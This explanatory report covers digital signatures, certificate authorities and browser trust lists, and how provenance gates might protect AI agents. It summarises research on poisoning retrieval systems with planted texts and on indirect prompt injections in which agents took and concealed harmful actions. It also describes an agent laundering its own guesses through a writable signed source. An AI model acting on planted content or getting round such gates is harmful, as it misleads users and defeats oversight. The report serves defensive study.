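# Who holds the signing keys when AI trusts only signed information

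## Signatures, certificates and lists of trusted signers

A digital signature is a code that software computes from a piece of data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the secret key made the signature and whether the data has changed since. Web browsers use signatures to verify websites, phones and computers use them to verify software updates, and some cameras attach them to photographs.

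Signatures may also protect AI systems from deception. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, reading outside sources and taking actions, can act on a forged document or a web page planted by an attacker. One proposed defence is to let AI systems use only information that carries a valid signature from a recognised signer. Somebody then has to decide which signers to recognise, and AI systems will not use sources that fail to qualify. The question of who "holds the keys" conflates four different jobs, only one of which involves holding the key that signs the information.

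### Signing and checking one document

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a digitally signed report that the town's drinking water has failed a test for lead. A resident asks an AI agent whether the water is safe, and the agent finds the report.

To sign anything, the newspaper needs a pair of keys that software generates together. It keeps the signing key (called the private key in technical standards) secret and publishes the other, the public key. US federal agencies follow the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from NIST, the government's standards institute, and the standard's procedure is typical. The newspaper's software usually begins by running the report through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length called a digest. Moving a single comma gives a different digest. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a text that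 produces a given digest, or two texts that share one. The software then combines the digest with the signing key to produce the signature, which the newspaper publishes with the report.

Very small numbers can show the arithmetic of RSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves. In this example, the public key is the pair 55 and 3, the signing key is 27, and the report's digest is 8. To sign the report, the newspaper's software raises 8 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. To check the signature, the agent's software raises 2 to the 3rd power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 8. It also computes the digest from the report it received. The two numbers match, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the report so that its digest became 9, the numbers would not match.

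A forger would need the number 27, which they could work out by finding the two primes that multiply to 55. That is easy for 55, but NIST requires a number of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits. Real schemes also pad the digest before the calculation. NIST does not expect any of its three methods to withstand a large quantum computer.

So far the agent's software has verified only that somebody with a certain key signed the report. NIST points out that anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, organisation, product or person. An organisation that checks applicants and issues certificates is called a certificate authority (CA). *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia's certificate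 as an example. Its main fields are the holder (any address ending in wikipedia.org), the issuer (a branch of DigiCert, a US company), a serial number, and the dates between which the certificate is valid.

But a certificate is itself a signed document, so the software has to check the authority's signature too. The internet's certificate standard, by Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*, handles this with a chain. At the top is a root certificate, which belongs to an authority that the software trusts directly. Below it there is usually an intermediate certificate, which the root authorises to issue certificates on its behalf. For the water report, the agent's software would work down the chain:

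1. It takes the root's public key from its own trust list, the set of authorities it accepts, and uses that key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate.
2. It takes the public key in the intermediate certificate and uses it to check the signature on the newspaper's certificate.
3. It takes the public key in the newspaper's certificate and uses it to check the signature on the report.

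The software also checks that each certificate along the way is within its valid dates, that its issuer's name matches the holder's name on the certificate one level up, and that nobody has revoked it. The intermediate certificate must also carry a mark showing that its holder may issue certificates. Without this rule, the newspaper could use its own certificate to issue one in the name of the water company.

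A chain of certificates ends at a root authority, which signs its own certificate. This proves very little, since anybody can do the same. Software accepts the root because it is on the trust list, and the checking procedure is the same whichever roots are listed. Cooper and colleagues call the choice of root "a matter of policy". They also designed the system to ask little of ordinary users, so in practice the maker of a browser or operating system installs the list and most people never see it. The mathematical checks therefore depend on an organisation's decision about whom to include.

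A certificate can also become invalid before it expires, for example because the holder changes its name, an employee leaves or a thief copies the signing key. The authority then revokes the certificate, traditionally by adding its serial number to a signed list that it publishes every hour, day or week. As Cooper and colleagues acknowledge, software may go on accepting a revoked certificate until the next list comes out. Querying the authority online is faster, but the software then has to trust the service that answers.

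### Authenticity and truth

If every check succeeds, the agent's software has confirmed the report's authenticity, meaning that someone signed it with the newspaper's key and that it has not changed since.

A valid signature does not show that a report is true. If a reporter misreads a laboratory's figures, the signature on the mistaken report is just as valid as one on a correct report. Checking the signature also doesn't show whether the newspaper meant to sign. Publishing systems often sign pages automatically, so an intruder who adds a page to the queue will get it signed too. Theft of the signing key is worse, because a thief with a copy can produce signatures that no check will distinguish from the newspaper's own. This is why NIST treats the security of the whole system as dependent on keeping that key secret.

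The bodies that run signature systems acknowledge these limits. Extended Validation, the strictest common web certificate, requires the certificate authority to identify the legal entity behind a website. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), which certificate authorities and browser makers write together, even this certificate gives no assurance that its holder obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. C2PA (2025), an industry coalition that sets a standard for signed records of where media files came from, likewise says that these records, called Content Credentials, contain no judgement about whether the recorded history is true. A successful check shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known trust list.

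People can also read too much into a failed check. If the newspaper corrects a misspelt street name and forgets to sign the report again, the check will fail even though the report is now slightly more accurate. NIST's standard states that a failed check supports no inference about whether the data is correct. A rule that discards everything without a valid signature will therefore discard some true and useful material, and how much depends on who signs.

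Signatures are still useful to an AI agent. An attacker who wants to plant a false water report has to steal a key or deceive a certificate authority, whereas without signatures a copied logo and a similar web address might be enough. A newspaper that signs a false report will also find it hard to deny later that the report was its own, a property that NIST calls non-repudiation. The agent can be fairly confident which newspaper a report came from, but it still has to judge whether that newspaper is a good source on water quality.

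### Who can shut a source out

If the resident's agent refuses all unsigned material, any one of four parties can keep the water report from the resident without the others' consent.

The signer is whoever controls the signing key, and that may not be the newspaper. Small publishers often rely on a hosting company, which may hold the key for them. If the company closes the account, the report goes unsigned, even if everyone else would accept it. The company could also sign things the newspaper never wrote. NIST similarly warns that a third party who generates a key pair for someone else must be trusted not to pose as the owner.

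A certificate authority can decline to issue the newspaper a certificate, or revoke the one it has. The newspaper would keep its signing key and could still sign, but the agent's software would no longer connect the key to the newspaper's name. Azevedo and colleagues recount that certificate authorities revoked certificates for Russian websites en masse after Western countries imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine.

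The list operator decides which authorities are on the trust list. If it removes the newspaper's authority, every publisher that depends on that authority can no longer rely on its certificates, including publishers that did nothing wrong. Russia's government responded to the revocations by issuing certificates from its own authority, but Chrome and Firefox did not recognise it. List operators also act for purely technical reasons. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome intends to stop trusting authority keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, from 15 March 2027, as part of a move towards cryptography that can resist quantum computers. Visitors to a site whose chain includes such a key will see a full-page warning. The site's owner can avoid this by getting a new certificate in time, but does not set the deadline.

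Finally, the company that develops the AI system or the organisation that deploys it decides what happens to material that has no valid signature, and it needs no key to do so. NIST's standard leaves this to each organisation's policy. A deployer could have the agent discard the water report, use it with a warning, or treat it like any other page. Chrome has a mild rule of this kind. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2026 the browser has by default asked all users for permission before it opens an insecure connection. Readers can still click through to a newspaper that has no certificate, but if an AI agent silently drops the page, the resident never learns that it exists.

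A certificate authority has less power over a newspaper than a list operator or an AI developer does. A newspaper that one authority rejects can apply to another, because a web trust list normally includes many. It cannot choose the list operator or the AI developer in the same way, because the resident's choice of software determines both. Even the choice among authorities is narrower in practice. In data that Azevedo and colleagues collected in February 2025, Let's Encrypt, a free authority in the United States, had issued about two-fifths of the certificates for popular websites in the European Union, and about the same share in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

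One company can also do several of these jobs. Google Trust Services came second to Let's Encrypt in both groups of countries. Google also runs Chrome's trust list, signs for its own websites and develops the Gemini AI models. A publisher that has a dispute with one part of such a company may have to deal with the same company at the next step, though this overlap is not evidence of abuse.

### Websites, media files and AI agents

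Signatures bear on what AI systems read in three settings, and the four jobs fall to different organisations in each.

| | Websites | Media files | Sources that AI agents consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | The website's server | A camera, editing program or other product | The data source, such as a weather service |
| Certificate authority | Organisations such as Let's Encrypt and DigiCert | Authorities that meet C2PA's requirements | An authority for each subject, such as health or law |
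| List operator | Makers of browsers and operating systems | The C2PA Conformance Program | The authorities themselves, through a registry of sources |
| Who decides about unsigned material | The browser maker, sometimes with the user | Each platform or program that handles the file | The agent's deployer, under a strict rule of rejection |
| Status | Deployed almost everywhere | Deployed, but optional | Proposed |

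Website certificates are by far the most established. Google found that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS, which secures web connections, rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and has since levelled off. But these certificates are of limited use to an AI filter, because the server's signature protects the opening of the connection and the article itself is unsigned. Once an agent saves the water report, or finds a copy on another site, the newspaper's web certificate no longer helps to show where the text came from.

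Content Credentials are stored in the file or in a separate record that points to it, so unlike a web connection, they can survive copying. They use the same type of certificate as websites, but C2PA keeps its own trust list instead of using the browsers'. A newspaper with a valid web certificate may therefore still lack one that is trusted for signing its photographs.

Some AI agents already sign the requests they send to websites, so that a site can tell whose agent sent them. A system in which sources also sign their answers, so that an agent can reject any source that doesn't, is still only a proposal. The fullest version is Bondar's *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Bondar would certify "data sources, not data content" and keep everything unsigned away from the agent.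 The draft, which expired on 2 September 2026, describes the default for current agents as the lowest of four levels, at which they have no guarantee of where their information came from.

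## How an AI system can be made to accept only signed information

AI assistants often look things up before they answer. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for the few passages that best match the user's question, and the language model writes its answer from those passages. This gives the model newer and more specialised information than its training data contained. But anyone who can add a document to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page, may be able to change the answer.

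### Planted documents and hidden instructions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured that chance. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard test sets, picked a wrong answer to each question, and planted five short texts supporting each wrong answer in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million genuine texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the system gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three sets. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave it for 88% to 98%.

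Five planted texts among millions are enough because the model reads only the five texts that best match the question. A text written for a particular question tends to match it better than a genuine article does. In these experiments, planted texts filled between 89% and 100% of the places, so the model usually received little or no genuine evidence.

An attack is harder with only one planted document, but *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one per question and still succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions. However, it tested only small models, and two of its three collections held no more than 200 genuine passages. The lowest success rates, 61% to 63%, came from the largest collection, which held about 9,000.

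Some published attack success rates are also too high because researchers count any answer containing the planted phrase as a success, even if the model mentions the phrase only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) retested the PoisonedRAG texts on a small Llama model in *Prevented is Not Protected*. With one planted passage per question, 60 of 100 answers on one test set contained the phrase, but a second AI model judged that only 35 endorsed it and another 9 were unclear. Zou and colleagues had checked some of their own counts by hand and found differences of at most eight percentage points, so the overcount probably matters most when the model also sees genuine evidence.

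Dahal and Xiong also tested defences that need no signatures. TrustRAG, a method that filters out suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the rest, cut the number of endorsed answers from 35 to 11. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised it to 61. A detector based on search scores caught 59 of 60 planted answers when one of the model's five passages was planted, but none when all five were.

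Attackers can plant commands as well as false facts. In a prompt injection, a web page, email or document contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But these are rates per attempt, and a real attacker may get many tries.

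A provenance gate is a rule that admits information to an AI system, or lets the system act on it, only if its recorded origin passes a check. The main security argument for such a gate is that a signature check would stop planted facts and planted commands at the same point, however well written they were, because neither would carry a recognised signer's signature. The argument fails for material that a recognised signer passes on unread, such as a command hidden in the readers' comments on an automatically signed page.

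### The Warrant Certificate Authority draft

Bondar's draft on warrant certificate authorities (WCAs) is the fullest design for such a gate, and it spells out steps that other proposals leave vague. "Warrant" here means the justification behind a claim. The draft has expired and is not a standard. Bondar submitted it as an individual, with no organisation named, in a category for information only.

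Bondar observes that agents tend to trust a tool's output as much as the tool itself. A respected database might return a figure from a retracted study, for example, and the figure would then look reliable too. Bondar calls this "semantic laundering" and argues that adding software to evaluate the content of each answer would only move the problem to that software. It would have to decide what each answer claims and whether the claim is justified. When there are too many of these decisions, they turn into routine approval, and the software's "certified" label would then make weak claims look strong.

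A WCA therefore audits each source once, when it registers, and never evaluates individual answers, much as a web certificate authority doesn't read a site's pages. Bondar's objection still applies to this design, at least in part, because a registered source's weak claims would also carry a certificate, which a user could easily mistake for a judgement on the claims.

The authorities form a hierarchy under a root authority, which Bondar would prefer a consortium or standards body to run. The root authority keeps its signing key offline, under the control of several people, and publishes a log of the authorities it certifies. Each authority below it covers particular subjects, such as health, law or weather, and audits the sources that apply to it. Its certificates should last no more than a year, and each renewal requires a new audit. The draft lists ten subjects to begin with, including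 pharmacology, court records and market data, and whoever maintains that list has some power over which kinds of expertise agents can use.

An authority can revoke a source's certificate if someone steals its key, if its institutional standing changes, or if it misrepresents where its data comes from. The authority can also revoke a certificate by its own "determination", which the draft does not limit.

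### A medical question, step by step

Bondar's worked example imagines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a registered database of drug interactions. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a medical agent whether ibuprofen is safe. The agent has no direct connection to outside sources. All its requests go through a separate piece of software called the provenance layer, which works in eight steps:

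1. The agent submits its query along with a new random number. The layer records both, with the agent's identity and the time.
2. The layer looks up the FDA database in the registry of sources and checks that its certificate is valid.
3. It forwards the query, the random number and the agent's identity to the database.
4. The database finds the answer, adds the time, signs everything and sends it back. In the example, the answer is that the two drugs have a "major" interaction of "high" severity.
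5. The layer checks the signature with the database's public key. If the check fails, it logs the failure and withholds the answer.
6. It bundles the signed answer with the database's certificate and the chain of certificates up to the root. Bondar calls this bundle a warrant certificate.
7. It adds the exchange to a log. Every entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.
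8. It delivers the answer and the bundle to the agent, or sends a notice of rejection.

The signature in step 4 covers the query, the answer, the time, the random number and the agent's identity. Because the database signs the query along with the answer, an attacker can't take an answer about one pair of drugs and attach it to a question about another pair. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer, and the agent's identity stops them from passing one agent's answer to another. The software also records the length of each item before hashing, because different sets of items could otherwise produce the same string. Unlike the protection from a web certificate, this signature stays with the answer, so an auditor can check it years later.

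Suppose the agent also finds a page about warfarin and ibuprofen on the website of a hospital pharmacy that has never registered. The page is correct and explains the risk of bleeding more clearly than the FDA entry does, but the layer rejects it at step 2 because the pharmacy isn't in the registry. A scammer's page claiming the combination is safe would fail at the same step for the same reason. To get its page accepted, the pharmacy would have to apply to the health authority, pass an audit and add signing software to its website.

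Bondar expresses the rule as a weight. Information with a valid warrant certificate gets a weight equal to its source's institutional standing in the subject, though the draft gives no formula for standing. If an answer has passed through several sources, the lowest standing among them applies. Information without a valid certificate gets a weight of zero and "MUST NOT enter agent reasoning context", so the agent can't read the pharmacy's page even as background. The layer reports to the agent only that it rejected something, and the draft doesn't require the agent to tell the patient.

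The agent's own statements also have a weight of zero, but the agent could get around this if it can write to a registered source. For example, it could write a guess in a hospital's record system, query the system later and get the guess back with a valid signature. Bondar used software to explore every state of a small model of the design. When agents could not influence registered sources, the fault appeared in none of the 286 states. Without that restriction, the fault could occur in three steps. Bondar's main remedy is to give agents read-only access to registered sources. An alternative is to keep giving a weight of zero to anything the agent wrote itself.

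The strict rule is the end point of a scale of four Warrant Attestation Levels (WALs), which organisations could adopt one at a time.

| Level | Main requirement | Bondar's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| WAL-0 | None | Exploratory research |
| WAL-1 | A log of sources and their answers, with signatures optional | General information retrieval |
| WAL-2 | Sources sign their answers, and the provenance layer checks them | Business intelligence |
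| WAL-3 | Every outside request goes through the layer and into the log | Medical decision support, legal research, financial trading |

An agent at WAL-2 may still have other routes to the internet, so only WAL-3 reliably keeps unsigned material out. For general information retrieval, Bondar suggests only a log, so a general-purpose assistant that refused everything unsigned would go well beyond what even this draft recommends.

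Bondar acknowledges that the design does not protect against a registered source that is wrong, a source that answers outside its field, an agent that reasons badly from good data, or an authority that colludes with a source. Bondar expects the cryptography to add less than a millisecond per query. The audits and the changes to every participating source would probably cost far more, but the draft contains no estimate of either.

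### Rejecting, discounting or limiting what an agent may do

Bondar's rule is a hard gate, which keeps out whatever fails the check. A soft gate lets that material in but gives it less influence. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a soft gate for government assistants that answer questions about taxes and benefits. This description comes from the paper's earlier version, subtitled *Provenance-Verified Defense-in-Depth*. The subtitle and much of the content later changed.

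Each document in Patil's system has a trust score, which ranges from 1.0 for federal law and regulations to 0.1 for anything unsigned. Agency publications get 0.8. The search software multiplies this score by how well the document matches the question. If an unsigned page is an excellent match, at 0.9, and an agency leaflet is a fair one, at 0.7, the page ends up with 0.09 and the leaflet with 0.56. An adjustable exponent on the trust score makes its effect stronger or weaker.

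If the model reads only the top five results, a page that scores 0.09 will rarely be among them. A soft gate can therefore exclude a source almost as completely as a hard one, and the exclusion is harder to notice because nobody receives a rejection notice. For legal and medical questions, Patil uses a hard gate that excludes everything with a trust score below 0.8. That rules out reports by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which score 0.6.

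Another kind of soft gate labels untrusted material and leaves the model to discount it. The evidence that this works is poor. Dahal and Xiong's cautionary instruction made matters worse, as described above. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested the standard warning that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, attaches to outside content. A leading model still took the harmful action in 19 of 20 trials of one attack. The test was small and covered only one scenario, but it supports their view that enforcement has to happen outside the model.

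Maloyan and Namiot propose an action gate, which lets an agent read anything but restricts what it does afterwards. They designed it for agents that run constantly on their owner's computer, with access to messages, files and scheduled tasks. The software tags every incoming item with its channel, sender and source device, and the model cannot edit these tags. Anything the agent produces from several items inherits all their tags. If it summarises a stranger's email, the summary carries the stranger's tag, and so does any command the agent writes after reading the summary.

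Before the agent sends a message, changes a file or schedules a task, software outside the model collects the tags of everything the model has seen in the session. The action goes ahead if every tag belongs to a source the owner trusts. Otherwise the owner has to approve it through a separate device that the model can't access. Each approval covers one exact action, including its content and destination, works only once, and expires if the agent doesn't use it in time.

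With a gate like this, the medical agent could read the hospital pharmacy's page and tell the patient about it, but it would need the patient's approval to cancel a prescription because of the page. The owner, not a certificate authority, chooses the trusted sources. An action gate does little against planted facts, though, because a false answer can harm a patient even if the agent does nothing else.

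The gate could also be tiresome. Because it takes into account everything in the session, every action after a single untrusted web page needs the owner's approval. People who get many such requests may stop reading them, and Bondar's draft cites earlier work arguing that human oversight becomes a ritual when the volume is high enough. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how often owners would have to approve an action.

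The design comes with a proof that no action can pass without trusted sources or a valid approval if seven assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that every piece of information the agent reads or writes goes through one of ten control points. The prototype covers five of the ten and passes its 42 software tests, but nobody has deployed the design or tested it against attackers who adapt to it.

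### An insider with a valid key

Signatures work best against outsiders. In the earlier version of RAGShield, Patil proves that if a system accepts only documents with valid signatures, an attacker who cannot produce one cannot succeed. Patil also argues that if a fraction p of the documents are signed, the attacker's success rate is at most (1 − p) times what it would otherwise be. This second claim is doubtful because Zou and colleagues needed only five texts among millions for their attack. Even a small unsigned portion may be enough for an attacker who can still add to it.

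Checking signatures gives no protection against an insider who holds a valid key. The April 2026 version of RAGShield, whose subtitle begins *Detecting Numerical Claim Manipulation*, states this as its first proposition. An employee with a key can alter a document and then sign it, and the signature will be as valid as one on an unaltered document. The check accepts every document the insider signs, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as it would with no check.

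In Patil's example, a tax deduction is $15,000, but an insider publishes a document with a valid signature that gives it as $15,500. Software that looks for unusual passages doesn't help either, because the true and false versions are almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9997 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

Experiments in the earlier version show the same pattern. Patil planted 63 documents in a collection of 500 passages and asked 200 questions. With signature checks alone, attacks by outsiders never succeeded. Insiders with valid keys succeeded on 8% of questions, and on 11% when they tailored their documents to the defence. Both rates were the same as with no defence.

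Patil's April version compares figures across documents to catch the false deduction. Three other sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, so the software flags and blocks the new document. Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications by the US tax authority, with 430 altered versions, and the software caught all 430.

That result covers only figures that appeared in at least two places, because Patil altered no others. A figure that appears only once has nothing to contradict it. The software also missed some figures in unusual formats, such as numbers written out in words, and when Patil tried seven ways of evading it, it caught 69% of the attempts. Legitimate updates also cause problems, because the first document to announce a new deduction will disagree with all the others. To address this, Patil gives the software a calendar of when agencies normally update their figures.

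Signatures help investigators after an insider attack, because they show whose key signed the false document. Patil's earlier version counts the chance of tracing the culprit as part of the defence, but tracing comes too late for a taxpayer who has already claimed the wrong amount.

### What deployed assistants check

Some AI services reject requests that lack a signature, but the signatures cover the model's own work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI systems while they run, describes commercial services that sign a model's reasoning and tool calls. Google's programming interface, for example, rejects some requests if a required signature is missing. The signature helps show that nobody has altered the model's earlier steps, but it provides no information about the web pages or documents the model has read.

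Chrome uses web addresses to gate outside sources. When Google's Gemini model carries out a task in the browser, separate software selects the websites relevant to that task. Under this system, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets, Gemini receives no content from other sites, even when it appears inside a page that Gemini is allowed to read. SecurityWeek reports that the software also separates sites that Gemini may only read from those where it may act, so the system combines a hard gate on reading with an action gate. Web certificates play an indirect part by helping Chrome confirm that it has reached the right site. But Chrome admits sites based on their relevance to the task and does not require their articles to be signed.

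Personal agents have less protection. Maloyan and Namiot examined April 2026 versions of OpenClaw and a similar agent, Hermes Agent, and found that by default neither enforces any rule about where information comes from. OpenClaw can prompt its owner to approve certain commands, but it doesn't take into account where the data behind a command came from.

Current guidance leans towards soft gates. *Data Provenance*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, recommends that retrieval systems filter and score their sources, and suggests citation counts and institutional affiliation as measures. It lists digital signatures among several ways to authenticate a document. Much of its advice comes from companies that sell related products.

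None of these systems or guides requires an outside source to have a valid signature before an AI model can read it. However, companies rarely publish the details of their internal assistants, so one that answers questions only from an organisation's own signed documents could already exist.

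## How browser makers came to decide whom the web trusts

Web browsers have depended on a list of recognised signers since the mid-1990s, though AI assistants that read the open web don't yet. The companies that make the browsers still decide who is on the list. They got that job because secure connections could not work without a list and they shipped the software, not because any law or treaty gave it to them.

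### From Netscape's built-in list to four root programs

Netscape's Navigator, the leading browser of the mid-1990s, needed certificates to make secure connections. According to O'Reilly's *Certification Authority Certificates*, an excerpt from a book on web security, no authority was offering them to the public when Netscape released its first test version. Netscape could have set up its own authority, but other companies might have seen that as anticompetitive. It turned instead to RSA Data Security, which had supplied Navigator's cryptographic software and already ran an authority for other purposes. In 1995 RSA spun off that business as VeriSign. An AI developer who introduced a strict provenance gate would have a similar problem, because the system would need recognised signers on its first day.

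A place on the list was worth a lot. *The Value of Public Roots*, an early slide from the COPA Commission, a US panel on protecting children online, says that anyone who used a private root had to get it into every browser in advance, and that 98% of browsers already trusted VeriSign's roots. A new authority could check its applicants just as carefully as VeriSign and still have little to sell if browsers didn't trust its root.

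Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of Netscape, started from Netscape's list. Around 2000, its developers went through the authorities in Netscape 4, adding those that had agreed and emailing others for permission. Their checklist sorted authorities by whether they had replied, not by how well they checked applicants. A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker objected that it was "presumptive at best" for software to install any trusted keys, and that users deserved more than the commercial authorities in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. But the contributor conceded that people would call Mozilla insecure or incomplete if it left out the usual roots. Mozilla published its first written policy for the list in 2004 (Mozilla, *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*).

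A root program is the staff and rules behind such a list. Apple has run one since at least 2005, and Microsoft built automatic updates of its list into Windows. Google's Chrome mostly used the operating system's list until Google announced its own in late 2020. Google launched its root program in September 2022.

Most other software uses one of these lists. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) examined the 200 most common browser and app versions in a sample of web traffic and identified the list behind 77% of them. Nearly all of those lists came from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Linux systems, Android and the programming tool Node.js copied Mozilla's, and some copies were almost two years out of date. An AI agent that fetches pages with a tool like Node.js may therefore depend on a trust list that its developer has never looked at.

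The list operators share information but have never merged their lists, because each wants to control the risks to its own products. A public website needs to work in all the main browsers, so its authority must be on every major list. Any one operator can therefore veto an authority.

### The CA/Browser Forum

An interviewee in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) said that for the first ten years, from 1995 to 2005, browser makers chose which authorities to list, but no common rules covered how those authorities issued certificates. By 2005, some authorities, such as GeoTrust and GoDaddy, had begun selling cheap domain-validated (DV) certificates, which confirm only that the buyer controls a web address. That year their competitor Comodo, one of the larger authorities, called a meeting in New York to "come up with a plan to kill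 DV Certs", according to a participant.

The established authorities wanted browsers to accept only certificates that also identified the organisation behind a site. They argued that competition from cheap certificates was lowering security standards, but it was also cutting their profits. The plan failed, and the meeting became the CA/Browser Forum. If the plan had succeeded, the free certificates that most small websites use today could not exist in their present form, because they are all domain-validated.

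The Forum's first standard covered only Extended Validation certificates. Its general rules, the Baseline Requirements, came in November 2011, a few months after an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar forged certificates for major websites. The requirements took effect in July 2012, and Mozilla required audits against them from January 2013.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* describe a voluntary gathering with no corporate status, but the Forum's rules matter because browser makers require authorities to follow them. In 2023, 55 authorities and 11 makers of browsers and similar software could vote. A proposal needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the software makers', as quoted in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot FORUM-9* (2019). Many members don't vote. Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC095v3*, reported that a set of corrections had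 passed with the votes of 24 authorities and only two software makers, Apple and Mozilla.

Website owners and ordinary users have no vote. Grindal and colleagues argue that certificate authorities represent websites, which are their customers, and that browser makers represent users. This works reasonably well for sites that already have certificates, but a site that no authority will serve has no representative.

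The authorities can vote down a proposal, but a browser maker can then impose it anyway as a condition of staying on its list. Google Chrome's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026) explains that some of Google's ideas go to a Forum ballot and others go only into Chrome's own policy. A Forum ballot in 2025 cut the maximum life of a web certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages that end in March 2029. Chrome's own policy limits how long a root can stay on its list. Google first proposed a limit of seven years, but the authorities' objections led it to settle on fifteen.

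Users also limit what browser makers can do. If Firefox alone refused to open thousands of websites, many people would switch to a browser that opened them. Grindal and colleagues point out that this gives browser makers a reason to adopt strict rules together.

### What an authority must do to be on the list

The current rules are in Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) and version 3.1 of Mozilla's Root Store Policy, in force since July 2026. They differ in detail, but a new authority has to do roughly the following:

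1. It creates a root key in front of an auditor, no more than five years before it applies.
2. It publishes a document that explains how it checks applicants and follows the Baseline Requirements.
3. It passes an independent audit, and repeats it at least once a year with no gaps for as long as the root is on the list.
4. It proves that it can issue certificates automatically, by running public test sites and renewing their certificates at least every 30 days.
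5. It applies through a database that the root programs share. Mozilla then opens the application to public discussion.
6. Once on the list, it publicly reports any failure to follow the rules, answers questions about it, and tells the browser makers before it changes owner.

Mozilla charges no fee for this, but the authority has to pay for its audits, staff and secure equipment. Mozilla estimates that a root typically takes two to three years to get onto the major lists. Both programs retire website roots after about fifteen years, so the authority has to keep applying with new ones. From September 2027, Chrome will normally allow each owner only two roots.

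The audits are also getting more demanding. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* explains that version 3.1 aims to make authorities' operations easier to understand and audit. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, each authority must obtain a detailed report on its security controls and how the auditor tested them. Mozilla can ask to see the report, but the authority doesn't have to publish it.

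Browser makers can reject an authority that meets every requirement. Mozilla bases its decision on the risk to typical users and does not have to explain it. It can also remove a root "at any time and for any reason", although an authority can appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders. Google Chrome's application rules likewise leave inclusion and removal to Google's "sole discretion".

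Chrome also requires that a root's value to users exceed its risk. Google measures value mainly by whether the authority is actively issuing certificates, how many valid ones are on the internet, and how much Chrome relies on them for its connections. The policy gives no formula or minimum number. In *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to the Forum, Google applied the test to roots that issue only test certificates.

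The test makes sense for idle roots, which benefit nobody but whose keys a thief could still misuse. It is harder on small authorities that people do use. A well-run authority serving 300 news sites in a minority language, for example, would account for very few of Chrome's connections, even though those sites might matter a great deal to their readers. Chrome's application rules also exclude authorities that don't provide "a broad service to all browser users". If AI developers applied a similar test to sources of information, it would favour those that many people already read.

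### Why one weak authority endangers every website

Suppose the local newspaper gets its certificate from Let's Encrypt. A browser connecting to the newspaper's site has no record of that choice, and checks only that the certificate names the right address, is valid, and leads back to some root on the list. If a different authority, perhaps in another country, gives an impostor a certificate for the same address, it passes these checks too. If the impostor can also divert the newspaper's traffic, he or she can show visitors a false page over a connection that looks secure.

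The web's original design let any authority issue a certificate for any name (Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2024, *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?*). A site's owner can now publish a record that names the authorities it permits, and the Forum has told authorities since 2017 to check for one. Only 5.2% of the four million popular domains that Tehrani and colleagues scanned had such a record. The record also works only if the authority is honest and its systems have not been compromised, because the authority does the checking.

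The security of every site therefore depends on the weakest authority on the list, and a longer list is more likely to include one that fails. Suppose each authority has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in any year, and that failures are independent. The probability that 100 authorities all get through the year safely is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one serious failure is about 39%. With 10 authorities it is about 5%.

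The 0.5% is illustrative. Real authorities vary in risk, so removing the ten worst would help more than removing ten at random. Their failures also aren't fully independent, because authorities may use the same software or attract the same attackers. For a given failure rate, shared causes would lower the chance of at least one failure in a year below 39%, but make it more likely that several authorities fail together.

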